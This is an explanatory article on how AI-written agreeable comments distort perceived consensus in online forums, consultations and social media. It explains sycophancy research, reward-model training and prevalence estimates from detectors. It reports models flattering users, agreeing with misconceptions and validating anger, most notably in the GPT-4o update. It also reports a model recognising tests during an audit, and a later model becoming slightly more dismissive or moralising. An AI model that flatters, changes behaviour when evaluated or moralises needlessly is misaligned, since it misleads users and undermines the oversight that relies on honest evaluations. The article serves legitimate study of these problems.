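# Machine-written agreeable comments and how they change perceived consensus in online deliberation

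## What an agreeing comment tells a reader

Online deliberation is discussion over the internet in which people work out what to think or do about a shared concern. It happens in the forums of software projects and self-governing communities, in the comment sections under news reports and social media posts, and in public consultations, where a public body invites comments on a plan before it decides. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of those comments. Often these are agreeable replies, which endorse, praise or restate the post they answer and add little or no independent judgment. Readers use comments to gauge what other people think, so such replies can mislead them even when every sentence is true.

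Suppose a member of an online community proposes spending part of the common fund on translating its documents. Within a day the post has twelve replies. One commenter calls the proposal thoughtful and well structured, another thanks the author for drawing attention to accessibility, and most of the replies repeat the proposal's reasons in slightly different words. Nobody objects. An undecided member who is bothered by the cost reads the replies. She has to decide whether the community supports the plan and whether to raise her concern.

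Her guess about the community is her perceived consensus, a reader's estimate of how many people in a group hold a view, which may differ from the actual number. The replies may also sway her own opinion of the plan, since other members may know things that she doesn't. The psychologist Robert Cialdini coined the term "social proof" in 1984 for treating what other people say or do as evidence of what is true, good or normal. The habit isn't foolish, but how badly it misleads her depends on where the twelve replies came from.

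In some forums, a member who mistakenly thinks a proposal is settled and stays quiet has in effect consented to it. ArbitrumDAO, an online organisation whose members vote on how to run a blockchain network, published a *Proposed Amendment to the Code of Conduct* to deal with a rise in low-value, apparently machine-generated comments. Under the forum's procedure, the amendment would pass without a vote unless people holding 5% of the voting power objected in the comments within 14 days.

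### Three beliefs that a reply can change

Twelve supportive replies can influence what a reader believes about how many members agree, how good the proposal is, and whether the commenters are people. A reader can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, though they are easy to confuse.

A bare "I support this" is evidence of one member's opinion, but little evidence that the plan is sound. "Excellent analysis of the costs" is a judgment of quality, and only indirect evidence of how many people support the plan. So a reader may conclude that the plan is popular and still think it poor. Or she may ignore how many people support it, but think better of it because twelve commenters praised something in it.

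Whether the commenters are people matters more to the reader's count of supporters than to her opinion of the plan. If she learns that programs posted all twelve replies on their own, she should drop them from the count. Her opinion need not fall all the way back to where it started, because a machine-written reply can contain a good argument, which she can check for herself. Even if the commenters are real people, she can't conclude from that alone that they support the plan. A member may have posted a program's comment under a real name without ever forming a view on translation.

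### Agreement, praise and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a person more than the evidence or its own assessment supports. The way developers train models is a major cause. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show" and note that it came to mean calculated insincerity for personal gain. That meaning assumes a person with a motive, but here the word describes a pattern in a model's output, whether or not the model has a motive.

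It is harder to distinguish ordinary agreement from sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does so using questions with known correct answers. When a model echoes a user's claim, the agreement is genuine if the claim is correct, and sycophantic if the claim is wrong and the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. This works well for arithmetic, but not for questions without a known correct answer, such as a decision about a translation budget.

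Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test that can do without one. It has three conditions, and a response must meet them all:

- The user expresses a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of themselves.
- The response moves towards it.
- The move costs something in reasoning: a premise goes unexamined, say, or a relevant alternative drops out.

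Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not meet this definition by themselves. It is the more useful definition for forum replies because it depends on the loss of independent judgment rather than on factual error.

Praise needs separate treatment. As Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, observe, a model can disagree with someone while praising them too much, or agree without any praise. They treat praise as a problem only where it exceeds what the situation warrants. In simplified form,

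$$X = \max(0,\; P - W),$$

where $P$ is the amount of praise in the response and $W$ is the amount warranted, which rises with the quality of the contribution relative to what one would expect from that person. Congratulating a child on adding five and five is fine; the same words to a mathematics professor are flattery. In a comment thread, excess praise mostly affects what readers think of the post's quality, while unearned agreement mostly affects their count of supporters.

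These definitions assume a model talking with one user, but a thread involves more people. One person asks for the reply, the author of the post receives the compliment, and everyone else reads it as a member's own opinion. Flattery in a private chat can mislead the person it flatters, but once someone posts it, it can mislead every reader about what the commenter thinks. Not every agreeable reply comes from sycophancy, since a model that writes fifty compliments on request is following an instruction.

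### How machine-written agreement enters a thread

Machine-written comments most commonly come from reply assistants, tools that draft a comment for a real person to post under their own name. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop — and AI Comments* describes comments on LinkedIn that are suspiciously formal, repeat the same format, or just summarise the post. People use these tools partly because commenting gets them seen. Comments also help the post's author, since LinkedIn's ranking system treats a heavily commented post as popular and shows it to more people. Someone can comment for either reason without agreeing with the post.

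How much the person contributes to such a comment varies widely. When LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, announced measures against low-quality AI content, he noted that many people use AI to refine their own thoughts (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). At the other extreme, the nominal author only skims the text before pasting it in, without filtering, fact-checking or criticizing it, a practice Gwern objects to in *LLM acceptable use policy*. Both kinds of comment appear as a named person's considered reply.

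Other replies come from automated accounts that are run to gain attention or standing, with no person reading the thread. In the discussion *Are you experiencing AI based spam?*, a forum administrator reports that machine-generated answers increased after the site raised the reputation an account needed to start new posts. The answers contained no obvious spam links, only generic text that did not help with the question, and the administrator guessed that bogus accounts were slowly building up reputation. The administrator calls these replies generic, not supportive, but bland approval suits the purpose well because it fits under almost any post and gives people little reason to complain.

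The remaining way is for one operator, the person or organisation that runs the accounts, to post through many personas, or invented identities. This is a form of astroturfing, an organised campaign made to look like the spontaneous opinion of many unconnected people. Kovic, Rauchfleisch and colleagues, in *Digital astroturfing in politics*, define the online political kind as manufactured, deceptive and strategic top-down activity that mimics bottom-up activity by autonomous individuals. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* applies the term to centrally coordinated campaigns whose participants pose as ordinary citizens acting independently, whether or not their accounts are automated.

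OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and linked to a marketing firm in the Philippines. The firm's users had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about politics, suggest themes for replies, and write short comments in bulk on each theme, typically of up to ten words. Many praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos from five channels that the same operation ran. OpenAI found little evidence that real people took the material up, so the case shows how the method works but is weak evidence that it influences people. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that a Chinese operation also generated both posts and the comments replying to them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used invented American and Chinese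 immigrant personas to encourage an influencer whose content criticised the United States.

According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an operator can assemble a persona of this sort from a name, a profile picture, biographical details, regional references, religious symbols and political memories, so that it passes for a member of a particular community. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that a single adversary could run thousands of these personas. They call the resulting appearance of wide agreement synthetic consensus.

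Some campaigns combine real people with central control. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe apps that let an organiser send out one directive, which a model turns into thousands of differently worded messages for supporters to post on their own accounts. They call this "cyborg propaganda" and cite a commercial platform, LogiVote, with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. A reader who checks will find that the posters are human, but will still be wrong about where the messages came from and whether they are independent of one another.

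Public consultations raise the same difficulty, and it can be hard to establish what happened even afterwards. In 2025 the air quality authority for much of Southern California considered fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy tools. An ordinary agenda item draws a handful of comments. Staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, and five answered. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. The board then rejected the rules seven to five, though it also faced the threat of a federal legal challenge and opposition from residents who attended in person or online. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI, and five answers are too few to show how many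 of the 20,000 comments were genuine.

The case may well mix several problems. The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) treats the three kinds of comment in its title as separate challenges. For example, a person can sign a mass-produced letter with their own name and agree with all of it.

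### Deceptive and incidental false agreement

A persona operation aims to deceive readers about opinion, and it works only if they take the personas for separate people with their own views. An automated account that is collecting reputation deceives readers into thinking it is a member, but its operator need not care what they conclude about the translation plan. Someone who posts a machine-drafted compliment under their own name may not intend to deceive anyone.

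Yet the reader can end up with the same mistaken count. Suppose two of her twelve replies come from members who considered the plan and had a model tidy their English. Another six come from members who clicked on a suggested comment to be seen taking part, and four come from accounts building up reputation. She sees twelve supporters, but only two people considered the plan and backed it. Nobody set out to mislead her. She would see the same page if a single operator had written all twelve replies to make readers misjudge opinion. The operator's false agreement is deceptive, while the agreement in the mixed thread is incidental because it misleads only as a by-product of people and programs with other aims.

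Rules that target bad intent will tend to miss machine-written agreement that distorts perceived consensus unintentionally. In 2018 Facebook (now Meta) defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as groups working together "to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing" (quoted in Kunst and colleagues). Six members who each click on a suggested reply don't fit this definition, because they have not worked together and are who they say they are. According to the ArbitrumDAO proposal, machine-generated content on the DAO's forum is rarely malicious and perhaps not bad enough to count as spam, but its volume buries substantive contributions.

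### What makes a supportive reply harmful

The six clicked replies would have appeared whatever their posters thought of the plan. A reader can learn something about a commenter's opinion from a reply only if a different opinion would have led to a different reply, or to none. That isn't the case when a tool drafts approval by default and the person posts whatever it produces.

Agreement, brevity and repetition do no harm in themselves. A member who reads the proposal, thinks about it and writes "agreed" is a genuine supporter, even though the comment adds nothing to the argument. An empty comment is therefore not a reliable sign that genuine support is missing. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update*, LinkedIn's new detection systems target replies that merely parrot the original post, as well as comments that automation tools put out in bulk. Parroting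 is a fair reason to show a comment to fewer people, but some people who parrot a post have thought about it and agree. One reply to the ArbitrumDAO proposal expresses strong support and then more or less repeats the proposal's reasons. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a model was used to write it, or whether its author had thought the matter through.

Help with wording is also harmless, so long as the view is the person's own. Another participant in that discussion, whose first language is not English, uses AI to structure and express arguments but insists that "the ideas and opinions are mine". The proposal supports using AI for drafting and translation. In *Do we want bots talking here?*, a thread on a robotics forum, one contributor accepts using AI for proofreading, translation and rough drafts that a human then reviews and edits, but does not accept having a model argue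 on someone's behalf in the comments. Social Media Today quotes a statement by LinkedIn's Laura Lorenzetti that members may use AI to help them write, provided that their comments represent their own voice and perspectives.

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, is stricter. Its guidelines, quoted in Agarwal's *3,800 Developers Voted to Ban AI Comments on Hacker News*, prohibit both AI-generated and AI-edited comments on the grounds that the site is for conversation between humans. This rule protects readers' belief that people are talking to them in their own words. But readers don't need a ban on AI editing to estimate how many people agree, and the ban excludes some people who have real opinions but poor English.

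The distinction is less clear in the common case where a member who vaguely favours the translation plan asks a reply assistant for a comment. The assistant writes a confident endorsement with three reasons, and she finds it convincing and posts it. She now supports the plan, so it is correct to count her as a supporter. But the reasons, and much of the confidence, came from the model. If other members got their comments the same way, the reader is seeing one program's case for the plan under several people's names.

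## Why language models write agreeable replies

The reply assistant in that example turned a vague preference into a confident endorsement. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots to give answers people like. But this training is mostly about pleasing the person using the chatbot, and a forum comment addresses someone else, so the training only partly explains agreeable public comments.

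### How a preference becomes a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it on examples of good answers. Next, they train it on comparisons, in which a rater reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Suppose the question is "I think we should spend the fund on translation. Am I right?" Answer A is a yes with two supporting reasons, and answer B is a question about how many members would read the translations.

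People can't rate every answer that a chatbot produces in training, so developers fit a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, $r$. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

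The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and equal scores give 50%. Developers fit the model by adjusting it until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. If raters picked the agreeing answer in 60 of 100 comparisons like this one, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41.

Finally, developers tune the chatbot itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. A program that always kept the higher-scoring answer would keep A every time, although four raters in ten chose B. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the idealised case, tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the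 penalty. With even odds at the start and $\beta = 0.1$, the 60–40 preference becomes odds of about 58 to 1 for A.

A chatbot may learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, and even if raters don't want flattery. The reward model learns to favor whatever tends to accompany the answers raters choose, and if most users' claims are correct, good answers will often agree with them.

### How much raters favour agreement

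In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of which features predict that raters will prefer an answer. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that raters would choose an answer, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature shifted the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

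The team then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023, on 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher in 45% of cases. The researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive flattery. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic tuned Claude 2 against this preference model. But sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

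More recent evidence suggests a smaller role for raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the crowdworker dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate.

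However, when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. So the pressure to agree depends a good deal on who does the rating and what they think they are judging. Small average gaps can still have a large effect on the finished chatbot, since tuning can magnify them. The study checked the raters' choices but did not train a model on them.

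Developers also use language models as raters, which can make replies more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking guides for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on guides that either emphasised or suppressed each one. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test responses when the values were emphasised and in 36.9% when they were suppressed. The difference was modest even though the values were chosen to produce one, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

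### The GPT-4o update and newer models

The best-known failure of this kind is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

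OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But the episode shows that user approval is a poor check on flattery, because users may like being flattered.

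Models released since then differ widely. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising became slightly more common, so a developer can overcorrect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from different companies 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by about seven percentage points on average, 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their makers' latest, but the results vary too widely for sycophancy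 to be a fixed property of language models.

Low sycophancy scores need some caution, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. These were general audits, so they don't show that any sycophancy score is wrong.

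### When the user asks for a reply to someone else

All these sycophancy tests measure whether a model agrees with its own user. Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a study of 266 people and 50 controversial topics. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards that of the person talking to it.

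A member might paste the translation proposal into a chatbot and ask it to "write a reply to this post". If she adds that the plan is a waste of money, a sycophantic model will probably help her attack it. If she adds nothing, the model has no opinion of hers to agree with. Under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, praise written at her request wouldn't count as sycophantic. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a sycophancy test and still praise every post it is asked to reply to.

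A request that only asks for a comment favours praise for other reasons too. Someone who asks for a comment without having anything to say probably wants to be noticed, and a compliment is a safe way to get the author's attention. Politeness is also safer because the comment will appear in public under the user's name, and a mistaken criticism would embarrass them more than an undeserved compliment.

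The lack of an opinion may be the main cause. An objection to the translation plan needs grounds, such as the cost of an earlier project or a better use for the money, but the prompt contains only the proposal and its author's reasons. A reply that thanks the author and repeats those reasons is relevant, fluent and unlikely to contain a factual mistake. This explanation fits the replies that people complain about, but it is inferred from the prompt's contents. Testing it would require varying the user's aims, the expected manners and the available information separately.

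### Guessing the most common opinion

A model that doesn't know what its user thinks can still guess. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, show that the best guess is always the most common opinion. Applied to comments, the argument runs as follows. Suppose 60% of people who request a reply would be happy with a supportive one and the other 40% with a critical one. If the model writes a supportive reply with probability $q$, the share of users it satisfies is

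$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Suppose 60% of users want replies that support a post, 40% want replies that criticize it, and a model can't tell which users want which. Supporting every post satisfies 60% of users, whereas matching the 60/40 split satisfies only 52%. A model that does its best for each user separately would thus turn a 60% majority into unanimity.

To see whether models exaggerate majorities in practice, the authors used a large American survey from 2020. They divided the respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer two of the survey's questions as a member of each group. On abortion, more than 95% of responses were the same in 40% of the real groups, compared with 80% of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On immigration, the figure was 30% in the survey and nearly 100%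 for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

The real difference may be even larger, because the survey had only about 16 respondents per group (about 6,500 in total), and very small groups often look unanimous by chance. The models also sometimes got the most common opinion wrong. When the researchers specified all four characteristics, GPT-4 mostly chose to allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. When they specified fewer, it mostly chose to leave the decision to the woman, which was the most common answer in the survey.

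The mathematical argument explains only part of this. It applies to training that rewards a model for pleasing each user, but a model that only learns to predict text does best by reproducing the proportions in its data. Choosing a numbered survey answer is also a different task from commenting on a proposal, so the study supports only the narrower claim that, when asked to speak for a group, these models made the group look more united than it was.

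### GPT-4 in Reddit threads from 2016

*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) reports the experiment closest to the request "write a reply to this post". Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo used threads from two Reddit communities during the 2016 presidential election, one supporting Donald Trump and the other Hillary Clinton. They removed the last comment from a thread and had GPT-4 (gpt-4-turbo) write a replacement. The experiment covered more than 10,000 comments by 487 users, and they ran it five times.

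The model received the preceding conversation and one of four kinds of information about the commenter:

- the real user's comments from the year before;
- an invented comment supporting the community's candidate;
- an invented comment attacking that candidate;
- nothing at all.

More than half of GPT-4's replies favoured the candidate when it was given the supportive comment, but fewer than 30% opposed the candidate when it was given the hostile one. The result was similar with real users' histories. In the Clinton community 11% of these were against the candidate, and in the Trump community 22.3%, yet critical replies almost disappeared from GPT-4's output. The paper concludes that the model produces consensus more easily than dissent.

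That conclusion needs some qualification because the study measured support for a candidate, which can differ from agreement with the post above when that post criticises the community's own side. GPT-4 also labelled its own output. Safety training may have made it less likely to attack a politician, so its replies to a budget proposal might be different. The model used, gpt-4-turbo, is also several generations old now.

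### How rewriting changes an opinion

Many people write a comment themselves and use a model only to improve it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's edits change the opinion expressed. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). The main analysis included only rewritten posts that took the same side as the original.

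Even so, the models changed the strength of the opinions, usually in a consistent direction for each topic. For example, they made texts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. The direction depended on the topic and not just on what the writer thought, so this isn't sycophancy. Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable on every topic in the Twitter set except atheism. Those topics included both Clinton and Trump, which suggests a general tilt towards approval more than a party preference. Part of the shift might come from tone, if a classifier rates a politer version of a hostile post as less opposed.

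To estimate the effect on a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the views their contacts express. Let $\lambda$ be the weight people give to their original view. Suppose the writing tool keeps a fraction $m$ of each opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. If everyone has the same $\lambda$ and the total influence each person receives and exerts is equal, then

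$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{one-off shift}$$

The one-off shift is the average change when the tool edits everyone's original opinion once. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $m = 0.9$, the long-run shift is about 1.9 times as large, because people respond to edited opinions and the tool then edits their responses. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% used Gemma to edit their posts, the shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

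The simulation assumed that those users passed every post through the tool and that everyone took what they read at face value, so its result of 8.9 is not a forecast. The measured change in individual posts is firmer evidence. A lukewarm member who asks only for better wording may therefore post a stronger endorsement than the one she wrote.

### Do people simply ask for support?

Models may write supportive comments because people request them. For example, the Philippine marketing firm that OpenAI banned requested its comments, which is enough to explain their praise without a hidden tendency in the model. Members who use reply assistants may also use them mostly on posts they like.

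In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4's instructions alone don't explain why the hostile persona was much less effective than the supportive one. If the model had simply followed its instructions, the two should have worked about equally well. The surrounding thread may account for some of the difference, since most posts in each community favoured its candidate. Real people who disagree with a community may also hold back there.

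Without any user information, the model wrote mostly neutral replies about the candidate, with a slight lean in favour. This counts against the claim that models support whatever they are shown. Only 0.6% of these replies in the Clinton community and 1.8% in the Trump community opposed the candidate. The supportive persona therefore accounted for much of the open support, while the model's own tendency was mainly that it rarely objected. That tendency alone may mislead readers who take silence for consent, because neutral replies add activity under a proposal without the objections that members might have raised.

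## How much machine-written agreement is posted

How often readers meet such replies depends on how many replies models write and how many of those agree with the post:

$$\text{machine-written agreement} = \text{machine-written share of replies} \times \text{share of those that agree}$$

If models wrote a quarter of the replies on a site and 80% of those agreed, a fifth of all replies would be machine-written agreement. Researchers and companies have estimated the share of replies written by models on several platforms, usually with a detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. They have measured very little about how often those replies agree.

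Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) estimates that 10% of English-language web pages show signs of AI authorship, based on a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026. Web-wide figures are a poor guide to comments, because the share in comment sections can be far higher or lower.

### Pangram's count of what people scroll past

The largest recent count comes from Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI detectors. Its Chrome extension checks social media posts as the user scrolls past them. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Pangram's report of 9 July 2026 covers 1,002,627 posts and comments from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. The extension collected them after its launch on 24 April from users who had agreed to share their results. Pangram counted each item once and left out anything shorter than 50 words. On average, it flagged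 13.8% of items as AI-generated.

The rate depends heavily on the platform and the length of the text. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives these shares of fully AI-generated text:

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Most of these figures combine posts with the comments under them, but on Reddit the rate of AI-generated text differs greatly between the two. Pangram judged 98.1% of Reddit replies to be human-written, while it flagged 11.6% of the posts that start a thread. Posts were still about five times as likely as replies to be AI-generated when Pangram compared texts of similar length, so length doesn't explain the gap. Pangram's explanation is that Reddit's spam rules remove accounts that generate replies in bulk.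 If so, the low rate of AI-generated replies reflects what is left after moderation, and is weak evidence of how many machine-written replies people try to post.

On LinkedIn, posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, but this difference came from length. At equal length, comments were slightly more likely than posts to be AI-generated.

Reports of Pangram's data give different rates for LinkedIn comments. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the scanned items and 62% of the flagged ones, so Pangram must have flagged roughly 26% of the LinkedIn items (0.62 × 13.8% ÷ 1/3). Given the ratio of 1.35, the rate for comments would then be between 19% and 26%, depending on the mix of posts and comments. But 26% is lower than both LinkedIn figures in the table, so the published numbers aren't quite consistent. Social Media Today reports that Pangram found 30% of LinkedIn comments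 to be entirely AI-generated, based on 57,000 public posts. That figure may be right, or it may be the table's figure for short texts, mislabeled as a rate for comments. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that between a fifth and a third of the longer comments are AI-generated.

That is still more than ten times the rate for Reddit replies. According to Pangram's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, people are more willing to let AI write for them in professional settings, under their real names, than on casual or anonymous sites. This could mislead readers, who might reasonably treat a real name and a job title as signs that someone has thought about what they are endorsing.

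### How far to trust Pangram's figures

Pangram makes AI-text detectors, so it benefits commercially when people worry about AI text. Fortune (2026) reports that Substack, one of the five platforms in the data, announced a partnership with Pangram in July. However, Pangram also published the very low figure for Reddit replies.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, estimates that its detector wrongly flags about one in 10,000 human-written texts, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. (404 Media discloses that Pangram used to advertise there.) At that rate, a million items would produce about 100 false alarms, compared with roughly 138,000 flagged items. Even if the true error rate were 1%, there would be at most about 10,000 false alarms, and LinkedIn would still stand out.

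The Reddit figure is much more sensitive to detector errors. Pangram judged about 5,000 of the roughly 265,000 Reddit replies in the data to be something other than human-written. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written replies, those errors would account for roughly half of the 5,000. The share of Reddit replies that a model wrote could therefore be well under 2%, unless Pangram also missed many machine-written replies.

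The figures may also be skewed because the users chose to take part. Spero argues that they are a "lower bound", because people who install a detector probably dislike AI content and block accounts that post it. That is plausible, but people may also install one because their feeds are full of AI content, which would make the figures too high. Pew's count can't settle whether the figures are too high or too low, because it used a detector from the same company and sampled web pages, not feeds.

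### LinkedIn's own numbers

LinkedIn can see things that outsiders can't, such as how fast an account posts. In July 2026 its product chief, Srinivasan, said that the company detects and blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as saying that LinkedIn had stopped "billions of other automation attempts" in the previous couple of months. The article's headline wrongly describes those billions as comment attempts. At half a million a day, LinkedIn would need more than five years to block a billion comments.

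Even the smaller figure can't be converted into a share of what people read, because readers never saw the blocked comments, and LinkedIn didn't say how many others got through or how many comments people post in total. The count also covers only automated activity, so it may miss a member who copies a compliment from a chatbot and posts it by hand.

LinkedIn also publishes reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Social Media Today reports that the platform detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. Such activity may have increased, or LinkedIn may have become better at detecting it. The figure covers fake profiles as well as comments.

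Two later figures have similar gaps. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* reports that the button passed a million users within weeks of its launch. This shows that many members are annoyed, but the button appears on posts, and a click records only a suspicion. In November, Srinivasan said that views of low-quality AI comments had fallen by more than 20% in tests of a new ranking system (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). Without a starting figure, it is impossible to say how many views remain.

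### Long comments in 51 Reddit communities

*Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) provides a more detailed but older academic count for Reddit. It covers 38 million comments posted in 51 popular communities between January 2022 and December 2024. The team ran Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that checks how closely a text's wording follows the patterns a language model would predict. To avoid false alarms, they counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%, and they examined only comments of at least 250 tokens (a little under 200 words). About nine million comments, or 24%, were long enough.

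The researchers call machine text marginal overall, with peaks in some communities. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are calculated from their totals, and the last shows the highest share of flagged comments in any one month.

| Kind of community | Share of comments examined | Share of flagged comments | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
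| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
| Casual chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1% (r/funny, May 2023) |

Discussion communities, which include r/politics and r/changemyview, are the closest to deliberation. They had the lowest monthly peaks in machine text, but they supplied 21% of the flagged comments and only 16% of the comments examined. If those totals are plain counts, their average rate was somewhat above that of the whole sample and about twice that of the social support communities. La Cava and colleagues say that discussion communities consistently had the lowest rates, and suggest that people go there to express their own views. The low peaks show only that these communities had no large bursts of machine text, not that they had the least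 of it.

The highest peak is also doubtful. The detector was already flagging comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers looked at some of these comments and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attributed to earlier, cruder text generators. Teenagers could equally have written it, since a detector based on predictable wording may well flag repetitive human text too.

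The strict threshold surely also misses a lot of machine text. Lowering it from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated share. Some of the extra comments flagged would be false alarms, but the estimate depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

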